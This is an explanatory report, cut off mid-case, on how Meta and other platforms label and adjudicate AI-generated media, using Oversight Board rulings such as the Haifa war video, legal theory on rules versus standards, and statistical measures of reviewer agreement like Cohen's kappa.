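# How platforms decide disputes over AI-generated content, and whether vague rules can be applied consistently

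## How platforms decide disputes over AI-made content

Social media platforms carry large amounts of synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio generated or substantially altered with AI. Most of it causes no dispute, but a user may report a clip as fake, a creator may object to a label, or a fact-checker may find that a widely shared scene never took place. Deciding what the platform's rules require for that post, including on appeal, is called adjudication. It can end with the post left as it was, labelled, shown to fewer people or taken down, or with a penalty for the account.

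Some provisions in platform policies require little judgement. If a platform requires a label on every realistic AI video, the reviewer only needs to know whether the video is realistic and whether AI made it. Other provisions require more judgement. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, may label content if its subject is "a matter of public importance" and it creates a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public". Two careful people can disagree about whether the same video meets those criteria. Legal theorists call a provision a rule if its trigger is fixed in advance, and a standard if it leaves the judgement to the person applying it. Much of the argument about how platforms treat synthetic media concerns whether anyone can apply standards consistently.

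### One video, from upload to appeal

On 15 June 2025, two days into the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted a video to a Facebook page that posed as a news source and had 161,000 followers. The video showed ruined buildings, rubble and smoke, overlaid with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". It drew more than 700,000 views, although several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its content decisions, recorded what happened next in its ruling, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

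The person posting made the first decision, because Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that they have digitally created or altered. This user disclosed nothing. As the Board observed, someone already posing as a credible news source would not reveal the deception.

Meta's labelling software reads metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. At the time of the ruling, it could automatically label only still images, so a video would not get an automatic label if its poster did not disclose that it was AI-generated. A separate classifier, a model that identifies likely misinformation, flagged the video the day it was posted and queued it for third-party fact-checkers, the independent organisations that rate content for Meta outside the United States. None of them rated it, which was not unusual because Meta flags more material than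 they can review. Agence France-Presse had rated a very similar video, apparently first posted on TikTok, as false and AI-generated. But Meta applies an existing rating only to identical and near-identical posts, and the added text may have prevented a match.

Six users reported the post a total of nine times. Software chooses which reports a person will see, and it chose none of these. If it had, the post would have gone to at-scale review, where automated systems and frontline reviewers follow fixed instructions with little discretion. (Meta puts its review workforce at over 15,000 people and is moving more of the work to AI.) Those reviewers could not have applied the label that the Board later decided the post needed. Under what Meta calls an escalation-only policy, only its in-house policy team may apply that label, and only after someone has passed the case up to it.

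Nobody escalated the post, although the Board thought there were plenty of signs that someone should have: a large page, a viral post, a flag from Meta's own classifier, several user reports and a published debunking of nearly the same footage. Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of emergency measures for conflicts, but this changed neither the automated moderation systems nor the thresholds at which they act.

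One of the people who had reported the video appealed to Meta and exhausted its internal appeals process. The Oversight Board records no review of the post by Meta up to that point. Internal appeals can lead to human review. In another case, about protest footage paired with chants supporting former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, the Board noted that a human reviewer considered the appeal and upheld the original decision. The Haifa case suggests that users cannot count on human review when they appeal.

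The user had complained to the Board that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of realising that the video was fabricated, so the Board took up a question that the user had not really asked. Meta's policy team first looked at the post after the Board selected the case. The team found no ground for removal because, in its view, the video did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. It also took into account that no outside partner had flagged the post. It declined to add a label because too much time had passed for one to be relevant or urgent. The Board agreed with Meta about removal but overruled it about the label.

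Meanwhile, the Board's questions about the page had led Meta to investigate the accounts behind it. Meta disabled three: one for misrepresenting identity, one for sharing an owner with a disabled account, and one for using abusive methods to inflate engagement. This also removed the page and the video, so the post was already gone when the Board ruled that it should have carried a label.

This dispute involved almost every outcome available to a platform. While the video was spreading, the outcome was no action, which can mean that the platform never reviewed a post or that it reviewed and approved it. A label, the Board's preferred outcome, leaves a post up and gives viewers information about it. Reduced reach also leaves the post up, but fewer people see it. A fact-checker's rating of "false" or "altered" can reduce a post's reach, and some of Meta's detection systems demote a post temporarily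 while it waits for a rating. Whether they do so depends on which system flagged the post and on factors such as country and language, so two copies of the same video can spread quite differently before anyone has judged either.

Under its misinformation policy, Meta removes only narrower classes of falsehood, chiefly those likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, interfere with voting, or endanger public health. Its penalties against accounts range from reduced distribution and suspended features to permanent disabling. Meta permanently disabled the Haifa page, which had been eligible to earn money through its Stars programme. Comparisons between cases need to consider the grounds for a decision as well as its outcome. Meta removed the Haifa video because of the accounts' conduct, but a tally of removals would group it with posts that Meta judged too dangerous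 to leave up.

### Meta's three labels

Meta uses three labels for manipulated media. One of them, AI Info, concerns only how the file was made. Meta adds it automatically when its systems find industry-standard AI markers in an image, or when the poster discloses the use of AI, whether or not the content is likely to fool anyone. According to Meta's help page, the label appears on the post itself if the markers show that AI created the content, but in the post's options menu if they show only that AI modified it. Even a photo editor that uses AI to resize a picture or change its colours can leave such a marker.

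To qualify for the High Risk label, content must pose a particularly high risk of materially deceiving people about something of public importance, and there must be reliable indicators that it was digitally created or altered. The High Risk AI label also requires reliable indicators that AI was used. A misleading splice made by hand in ordinary editing software could therefore qualify for the High Risk label but not the High Risk AI label. Both labels are applied only on escalation. To establish where a file came from, the policy team may use internal sources, news reports or fact-checkers who can give a technical basis for their finding, such as an AI-detection model's output or a forensic expert's opinion.

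The High Risk labels did little to limit a post's circulation when the Board described them in 2026. Meta neither demoted the labelled posts nor withheld them from recommendations. A user who tried to reshare one might first see a pop-up, which may discourage some sharing. Some Board members thought this insufficient in wartime and wanted Meta to also demote labelled posts or remove them from recommendations.

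Meta applies its three labels in different ways, which affects how consistent the decisions are. Software can apply the AI Info label to millions of posts, because the label requires only a marker in the file or a declaration from the poster. For the High Risk labels, a person has to weigh the likely effect on the public. Meta gives that task to a small group, whose decisions should be more uniform than those of thousands of frontline reviewers. But most posts never reach the group, so the Board asked for more ways for automated systems and at-scale reviewers to pass posts up. It also asked Meta to report how many High Risk labels it applied in each quarter of 2026.

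### The rules in force in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its disclosure requirement to photorealistic still images and introduced reduced recommendation reach as a penalty for not disclosing. The requirement had previously covered only realistic video and audio, and Meta's help page gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label. The extension to images took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), which calls the basic label "AI content". Instagram's test for images is whether a person "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", according to the announcement quoted in KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026).

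When Meta detects realistic AI content without the required label, it can withhold the post from Instagram's Explore section, Reels suggestions and feed recommendations, though existing followers still see it. Meta notifies the creator, who can get back into recommendations by disclosing the use of AI or by requesting a review if Meta has made a mistake, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or Page, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. Instagram may also warn a creator before publication that its systems have found signs of AI, and show those signs. Adding the label does not reduce a creator's reach.

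In practice, Meta can penalize only the undisclosed AI content it detects. Its detection depends on industry metadata, including Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin and edits under the C2PA standard, and Meta concedes that it cannot label everything. If two people post the same AI photograph without disclosing it, and only one has stripped the metadata, that person's post may keep full reach while the other drops out of recommendations. Meta's systems will also sometimes flag content that isn't AI-generated. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission in its announcement that "our systems may not always get this right" and expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives.

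The new penalty fits poorly with the High Risk labels, because Meta now penalizes failure to disclose AI use but still mostly just labels deceptive content. An undisclosed AI photograph of an ordinary street market can be removed from recommendations, even though it deceives nobody about anything important. A fabricated war video whose creator disclosed the use of AI could carry a High Risk AI label and stay in recommendations, unless Meta has changed the label's effect since the Board described it.

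YouTube's disclosure rule is similar to Meta's. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* describes the rule, which dates from 2024, as covering realistic content that "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". Since May 2026, YouTube has applied the label itself if a creator does not say whether a video contains AI and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The label appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. It does not affect how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

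A creator who thinks YouTube has mislabeled a video can change its disclosure status in YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing videos. YouTube removes that option in what it calls a handful of cases. The two it lists are videos made with its own AI tools, such as Veo and Dream Screen, and videos with C2PA metadata showing that they are fully AI-generated. So when a disputed label is based only on YouTube's detection signals, the creator normally decides whether it stays. At Meta, a creator who denies having used AI has to request a review and wait for the company's answer. YouTube's policy lets honest creators correct a detector's errors, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels. Two equally synthetic videos can therefore end up with different labels because only one creator objected.

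The TikTok and X rules compared here date from 2025 and 2023, and may differ from what the companies enforce in December 2026. TikTok's community guidelines required a label on AI-generated or significantly edited content that showed realistic-looking people or scenes. They also banned some synthetic content even if it was labelled, including fabricated crisis events and material that misled people about matters of public importance. X's policy on synthetic and manipulated media did not include a general disclosure requirement. It prohibited media that might deceive or confuse people and lead to harm. Reviewers were to consider how far someone had altered the material, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues or serious harm. In the wording compared here, X left more to judgement than the other three companies because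 all its grounds for action depended on deception and harm.

The exceptions differ more than the triggers do. Meta exempts clearly stylised work, such as cartoons and animation, and minor edits, such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. When YouTube introduced its disclosure requirement, it exempted content that was clearly unrealistic or animated, that included special effects, or that used AI only to help with production. The exemption for special effects could be hard to apply, because a convincing explosion added to real footage of a street is a special effect that a viewer could easily mistake for a real event.

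Neither company's list of exemptions includes satire. Meta's misinformation policy mentions it only in the introduction, as an example of a harmless way people say false things, and not in the provision on manipulated media. A realistic spoof therefore seems to need disclosure on both platforms, and a reviewer considering a High Risk label has to decide whether viewers will recognise it as satire, without guidance from the public text. X's 2023 policy did exempt memes and satire, provided they did not cause significant confusion about whether the media were authentic, so reviewers still had to make much of the judgement that an exemption would otherwise have spared them.

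### Four sources of doubt

Two reviewers may reach different answers about a post like the Haifa video because the rule is poorly worded. They may also lack facts about how someone made the file, a second policy may support the opposite decision, or they may be following guidance that outsiders cannot see. These causes call for different remedies, since rewriting a platform's threshold will not help a reviewer who lacks metadata.

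Vagueness is the easiest to see. "Particularly high", "materially" and "public importance" are all matters of degree, and Meta publishes no scale for any of them. Even the Board departed from Meta's wording, which requires a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public. It found that the Haifa video "posed a material risk of misleading the public on an important matter". The Board may well have meant the same thing, but its version is easier to satisfy if read literally, so a reviewer who learned the test from the ruling might label more posts than one who learned it from the policy page. The December wording has the same weakness, since "minor edits" and "reasonably mistake" are judgement calls, as KBY Technologies pointed out.

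Reviewers who interpret the threshold the same way can still reach different decisions when some of them lack relevant facts. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. A reviewer who knew only about the attack would have left the post alone, while one who knew only about the forensic finding might have labelled it. A reviewer who knew both would have had the harder task of deciding whether a fabricated video of a real event materially deceives anyone. For the Haifa video, the available evidence was a published fact-check of similar footage and some unrealistic white birds in the scene. A reviewer who had seen neither would have had little other evidence, because posters can easily strip a file's metadata and some AI tools never attach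 any.

Policies can conflict even when the facts are clear. Meta's *Community Standards* include an exception that sometimes allows content that breaks the company's rules if it is newsworthy and in the public interest. Meta weighs that interest against the risk of harm. For example, a fabricated recording of a candidate could mislead people about how to vote, and newspapers might already be discussing it. The recording's importance to the election is a reason both to act against it and to let people see what the argument is about. Two reviewers could agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about which reason should prevail. The exception mainly affects decisions about removal. A label seldom creates such a sharp conflict, because people can still see the post.

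When a company's guidance is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has been consistent. According to the Oversight Board, the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels was in the Board's own decisions. Meta's policy warned that creators who fail to disclose may face penalties but did not specify them. Meta told the Board that it imposed penalties only on escalation, after repeated failures, and that they could affect distribution or temporarily suspend some account features. The Board asked Meta to publish its criteria, and the December announcement meets part of that request.

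Meta's policy team refused to label the Haifa video because it was too late, although the published provision on manipulated media does not make a label depend on how long a post has been up. If the team had labelled one copy of the video on its second day and declined to label another months later, an outside researcher would count this as inconsistent treatment. The team could reply that it had applied the same test of urgency to both, and nobody outside the company could check.

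### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency means that like cases get like decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, while accuracy means that a decision matches what the rule, correctly read, requires. One can increase while the other decreases, though people often confuse them. Weeks after the Haifa post went up, the Board did its own research and found several versions of the video and related screenshots on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled. Meta had treated these posts consistently but, on the Board's reading of the rule, wrongly.

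A platform's decisions can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. Suppose a rule, correctly read, requires a label on all ten identical copies of a video. If Meta labels none, its accuracy is zero, but all 45 possible pairs of copies are treated alike. If Meta then improves its detection and labels five, accuracy rises to 50 per cent, while only 20 of the 45 pairs now match, or 44 per cent. A creator whose copy was labelled could fairly complain of unequal treatment, even though Meta is making fewer mistakes. Beyond five labels, both measures rise, but consistency recovers slowly. With eight copies labelled, 29 of the 45 pairs match, or 64 per cent.

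Highly accurate reviewers will also be consistent with one another. If two reviewers each decide 95 per cent of posts correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent. But consistent reviewers are not necessarily accurate, since those who share a training manual can share its errors. Consistency is also easier to measure, because a researcher needs only the reviewers' decisions on the same posts. Measuring accuracy requires somebody to first establish the correct decisions, which for a standard such as "materially deceiving" means relying on the judgement of another group of people, who may themselves disagree.

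## Why vague rules lead to different decisions, and how disagreement is measured

Legal philosophers have long asked why careful people disagree about what a rule requires. The best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). The ban clearly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart argued that all general wording works smoothly for most cases, but that at some point its application becomes uncertain. He called this property open texture.

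He attributed this partly to language and partly to the people who write rules, who cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles has chosen peace and quiet over cars. If a child then arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has yet decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun, and whoever applies the ban has to choose. The AI-generated video of the real attack on Evin Prison is similarly hard to judge because it is unclear whether Meta wants to protect people only from false beliefs about events or also from false beliefs about footage.

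Adding definitions helps only up to a point. Hart noted that principles of interpretation are themselves general rules whose terms need interpreting. If a platform defined "materially deceiving" as "likely to change a reasonable person's view of an important event", reviewers would have fewer doubts about trivial posts, but they could disagree about what "likely" and "important" mean.

Hart thought that every rule had a core of clear cases. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disagreed, and in their 1958 debate he argued that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the park's ban on vehicles was meant to keep it out. A news programme that replays a fabricated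 clip to debunk it raises a similar problem. The clip is realistic and AI-generated, so a reviewer who follows the rule's wording may label the programme, while one who considers its purpose may leave it unlabelled.

Hart argued that precise rules work best where one easily recognised fact nearly always outweighs everything else about a case. His example was killing, which the law can forbid with a few listed exceptions, such as self-defence, because little else could justify it. The use of AI does not outweigh other facts in this way. Most people would see little in common between an AI-generated street scene and an AI-generated missile strike, so a rule triggered by AI use alone will either affect many harmless posts or need a long list of exceptions.

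### When it pays to decide in advance

The economic case for precise rules depends on when someone works out what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls a law a rule if this happens before people act, and a standard if it happens only afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for the adjudicator and for people trying to work out in advance what they are allowed to do.

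The number of decisions matters because a company pays for drafting once but for interpretation every time. Suppose a detailed rule costs $200,000 more to write than a standard and saves ten cents of reviewing time per post. It pays for itself after two million posts, which a large platform could reach quickly. For a type of post that comes up fifty times a year, the extra drafting would be a waste of money. By this reasoning, it makes sense for Meta to use a simple trigger for its AI Info label and a standard for its High Risk labels, for which it considers far fewer posts. If Meta escalated many more posts, as the Oversight Board wants, the case for a more detailed rule would be stronger.

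As Facebook grew, its hate speech policy expanded from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, with definitions, examples and exceptions replacing general terms. Meta then cut it to roughly 1,300 words. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *Bending the Rules*, argue that large language models nevertheless enforce the policy more like a standard, because they respond to context in ways that nobody has written down. A precise policy therefore does not guarantee that an AI moderator will apply it mechanically.

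Kaplow also separated timing from complexity. A rule can be complicated, and someone applying a standard may consider only one or two facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) provides some evidence of the latter. It found that simple decision trees using a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions, although the judges could have considered much more. A reviewer deciding whether a video is "materially deceiving" may likewise rely on a shortcut, such as whether it shows a war. If reviewers use different shortcuts, their decisions will differ even though each is following a fairly simple rule.

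### Three types of noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Bias is an error that people share, as when every reviewer is too lenient towards fabricated war footage. If some reviewers are too lenient and others too strict, their judgements are noisy even if the average is right.

Noise can be large. Sibony and Sunstein, summarising the book, describe a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. They divide noise into three types. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one reviewer labels more posts of every sort than another. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may decide differently when tired or hurried. Pattern noise occurs when people rank cases differently. One reviewer may take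 faked battle scenes most seriously, while another worries more about invented remarks by politicians, though both label the same number of posts overall. Pattern noise is often the largest of the three, and comparing how many posts each reviewer labels will not reveal it.

### A model of two reviewers

A simple model shows how the distance of a post from the threshold affects disagreement. Let *s* be how deceptive a post is. Each reviewer labels the post if *s* exceeds a personal threshold. These thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *t* and standard deviation *d*, called the spread here. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer labels the post is

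p = Φ((s − t)/d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Two independently chosen reviewers disagree if the first labels the post and the second does not, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. The chance of disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p).

| Distance of the post above *t* | Chance of a label | Chance that two reviewers disagree | Chance of disagreement if *d* is halved |
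|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half a spread | 69% | 43% | 27% |
| One spread | 84% | 27% | 4.4% |
| Two spreads | 98% | 4.4% | Under 0.01% |

In the last column, each post keeps its position and the thresholds are spread half as widely. A post below *t* produces as much disagreement as one the same distance above it, but most reviewers leave the lower post unlabelled.

Tighter wording can reduce *d* by helping reviewers agree more closely on where the threshold lies. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that revising ambiguous rules made a panel of AI judges more consistent. A smaller *d* narrows the range of posts that reviewers are likely to disagree on, but however small it becomes, two reviewers still disagree half the time on a post exactly at *t*. If posts are evenly distributed around the threshold,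 halving *d* halves the number of disagreements. Moving *t* changes which posts are difficult, and reduces disagreement only if fewer posts lie near the new threshold.

The model has so far included only level noise. Occasion and pattern noise also affect how far above or below a reviewer's threshold a post seems. If the three types are independent and normally distributed, the square of the total spread is the sum of the squares of their spreads. If the spreads are 3 for level noise, 2 for occasion noise and 6 for pattern noise, the total is √(9 + 4 + 36) = 7. Training that made every reviewer equally strict overall would reduce the total only to 6.3, whereas halving the pattern noise would reduce it to 4.7. A platform that trains reviewers only to be equally strict might therefore see little improvement.

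*d* is hard to estimate just by reading a policy. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by asking people with varied views whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases. The score for each case is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average judgement that the policy permits it. This is twice the chance of disagreement in the model, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The method can also separate the part of the score caused by individual raters' indecision from the part caused by differences between raters.

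They tested the method on 20 university speech policies and 20 cases based on real campus controversies, with 30 raters for each policy. The concreteness of a policy's words had little relation to how much the raters disagreed about it. A language model's ratings of each policy's ambiguity predicted disagreement only somewhat better. Using a model to simulate many raters judging specific cases worked better, although the correlation with human disagreement was moderate, at 0.48. A platform could therefore rewrite a policy in more concrete language without making its reviewers agree more often. To check whether the new wording helped, it would have to give reviewers the same posts under both versions.

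### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of posts on which two reviewers make the same decision. It can be misleading when few posts break a rule. Suppose that two reviewers each examine the same 100 posts, with these results:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 2 | 3 |
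| **First reviewer does not flag** | 3 | 92 |

Two reviewers agreed on 94 of 100 posts, so their raw agreement was 94 per cent. But 92 of those 94 were posts that neither flagged. Of the eight posts that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only two. Each reviewer flagged five posts, so a third who approved everything without looking would agree with either of them 95 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

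Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, credit Jacob Cohen with introducing a measure in 1960 that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged posts at random but at their usual rate. Both reviewers in the example flag 5 per cent. By chance, they would both flag a post 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time and both pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 90.5 per cent, and

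κ = (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. The reviewers in the example achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. The reviewer who approved everything would have a kappa of 0 with either of them. If the two reviewers had instead flagged the same 47 posts, passed the same 47 and disagreed on the other six, raw agreement would still be 94 per cent, but kappa would be 0.88.

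The same problem occurs in medicine. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* discusses a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60 and 82.5 per cent of cases. But if each member had called 80 per cent of the operations appropriate at random, they would have agreed on 68 per cent. A reader cannot tell how good the agreement was without knowing how often each member chose "appropriate".

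One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common violations are in the sample. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90 per cent of violating posts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, making their errors independently. If 5 per cent of the posts are violations, their kappa is about 0.41. If half the posts are violations, their kappa rises to about 0.72, even though raw agreement falls from 90 to 86 per cent. Research samples often contain far more violations than ordinary feeds do, so a kappa measured on one may make routine moderation look more consistent than it is. Kappas from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies also report the share of posts that each reviewer flagged.

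### Whether precise rules are better

The model gives a reason to prefer precise wording if that wording reduces *d*. The main objection is that a precise rule can treat unlike cases alike. Hart warned that fixing a term's meaning in advance settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they involve. Precise rules may also be easier to game, since clear boundaries let people "walk the line", as Keydar and colleagues put it. They describe early moderation software that had both problems. Filters for banned words could remove an innocent technical term from a discussion about cars, while users evaded them by misspelling obscenities. Meta's disclosure rule has the same two weaknesses, as the harmless street-market photograph and the stripped metadata show.

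Standards can be gamed too, if reviewers apply them inconsistently. In the model, a post one spread above the average threshold has an 84 per cent chance of being labelled. If someone uploads three copies and a different reviewer judges each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one copy goes unlabelled. The uploader only needs to know that some reviewers are more lenient than others, not where the threshold is. A precise rule prevents much of this, but makes it easier to design a post that falls just outside the rule.

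Kaplow's distinction between timing and complexity partly answers the concern that precise rules treat unlike cases alike. Drafters can write exceptions into a rule in advance, such as one for news reports that debunk a fake. The bail decisions also suggest that a standard does not ensure that reviewers will consider everything relevant about a case. But exceptions make a policy longer, and people may apply a long list of precise rules less consistently than a short list of vague ones.

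The evidence for this comes from nursing homes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared inspections in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, with those in the United States, which had more than 500 federal standards by 1986. The Australian standards included a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity, and the researchers had expected them to be unreliable. The researchers placed an independent rater alongside the government inspectors in a sample of homes. Before conferring, the rater and the inspectors gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes. When American state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart, they cited 437 deficiencies between them and agreed on only 8 per cent.

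Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the Australian figure includes homes that both sides considered satisfactory, while the American one counts only deficiencies that somebody cited. The kappa example produced both 94 per cent and two out of eight for the same reason. If the American teams each checked about 500 standards in 20 homes, they made about 10,000 pairs of ratings and disagreed on about 400. Raw agreement would then be about 96 per cent, higher than the Australian figure. But kappa would be only about 0.13, so the American ratings do seem to have been inconsistent. Chance is also a poor explanation for the Australian results as a whole, because homes met 12 of the 31 standards less than half the time.

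Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed inspections in both countries and concluded that American inspectors could not keep so many standards in mind. They often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite, so the long list gave them more discretion. Australian teams could discuss the evidence on every standard and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers, though Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states. Where the Australians were consistent, the reason may have been discussion, a short list and a shared understanding of the standards, rather than the vague wording itself. A platform whose reviewers work in many countries and have seconds for each post would find it hard to reproduce those conditions.

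The length of a policy may affect an AI moderator's decisions, even though the model can hold the whole policy in memory. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared the verdicts AI models gave when they saw one rule at a time with those they gave on the same rules when they saw the full set. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and the models tended to be more lenient when they saw the full set. So adding an exception to make one rule fairer could also change how a model applies the others.

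Precise rules are therefore easiest to justify when there are few of them and reviewers can check their triggers from the post or its file. Hart thought that every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply for themselves and questions left open for an official to decide later. A platform can do the same by using precise rules for routine posts and sending a post to a specialist team when applying the rule would clearly defeat its purpose. Reviewers would still have to agree on which posts to send, because the test for sending them is itself a standard rather than a precise rule.

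## Oversight Board decisions on fabricated political and war footage

The Oversight Board's written decisions give the facts of each case, Meta's reasons and the Board's own reading of the policy, so they show in unusual detail how people apply Meta's wording to particular posts. Five rulings between February 2024 and September 2026 concern fabricated or altered recordings of politics and war. Meta and the Board applied the policy the same way to an altered video of President Joe Biden. In each of the four later cases, the Board thought the post should have had a High Risk or High Risk AI label, and Meta had not applied one.

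### The Board's powers and its three-part test

The Oversight Board can uphold or overturn Meta's decision on a post, and its ruling binds Meta in all three types of case decision, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. A standard decision follows an in-depth review and includes recommendations, a summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case, and an expedited decision covers an emergency. A five-member panel decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision.

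A ruling has less force beyond the post itself. Meta must assess whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical content in a parallel context. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it can decline them.

The Board cannot hear every appeal, so it favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). Because its cases are not a representative sample of Meta's decisions, the share it overturns does not show how often Meta is wrong. In every case below, the person who appealed had reported a post and wanted Meta to act against it. None of the appeals came from a creator who objected to a label, so these cases can reveal missing labels but not unnecessary ones.

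The Board first checks Meta's decision against the company's own policies and values, and then against its human rights responsibilities. For the second check, it uses a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That treaty binds states rather than companies, but in 2021 Meta committed to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and the Board uses the test to work out what that commitment requires.

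A restriction on speech must pass all three parts of the test. The first, legality, requires a rule that people can find and that is precise enough for them to follow. The rule must also guide those who enforce it and not give them unlimited discretion. Second, the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that it is the least intrusive measure that would work and that its harm to expression is in proportion to the interest it protects.

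### The altered Biden video

In October 2022, Biden voted with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, as she had asked, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted seven seconds of the loop with a suggestive song and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, Meta closed the report automatically, and a human reviewer left the post up on appeal.

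The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) describes Meta's policy at the time, which was to remove manipulated video rather than label it, but only if the video met two conditions. It had to be edited or synthesised with AI, and it had to be likely to make an average person believe that its subject "said words that they did not say". The Biden clip met neither condition, because its maker had used ordinary editing to fake a gesture rather than speech. The Board agreed with Meta that the policy did not cover the post, and added that the looped footage was obviously altered and so unlikely to mislead people.

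Both conditions were easy to check, so Meta and the Board had little to disagree about. The Board still called the policy incoherent. Under it, Meta would have removed a convincing AI video of Biden insulting a voter but not one of him hitting a voter, unless the second video broke some other rule. Hart saw this weakness in precise rules. The drafters had set the conditions before they knew what fakes would look like, and people then applied those conditions consistently to cases they did not suit.

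The Board recommended that the policy cover audio as well as video, actions as well as words, and every method of manipulation. It also wanted Meta to specify the harms the policy was meant to prevent. The Board said that if a post broke no other rule, Meta should leave it up with a label and put the same label on all identical copies of the media.

The recommendation about copies responded to an inconsistency in labelling. Other posts with the same loop had gone viral in January 2023, and fact-checkers had rated many of them. But they had rated each post as a whole, so Meta's software applied those ratings only to posts with the same video and caption. If they had rated the video alone, the software would have labelled every near-identical copy. The post in this case, which had about 30 views, was not labelled because its caption was different. Meta was cautious about labelling posts with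 different captions because a caption might explain that the video was fake.

### The alleged election-rigging call in Iraqi Kurdistan

In 2024, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated audio, images and video "Made with AI" (The National, 2025). The Board's next case, decided in June 2025, concerned a two-minute audio clip that a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party had posted on Facebook less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary elections of October 2024. The caption described the clip as a recorded conversation in which Bafel and Qubad Talabani, two leaders of the rival party, planned to rig the vote. The outlet's page had about four million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views.

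Two users reported the post, and Meta closed both reports without human review. One of them appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal because of a classifier score. A separate system for detecting posts likely to go viral had also flagged the clip, but Meta closed that report because the post was not spreading fast enough.

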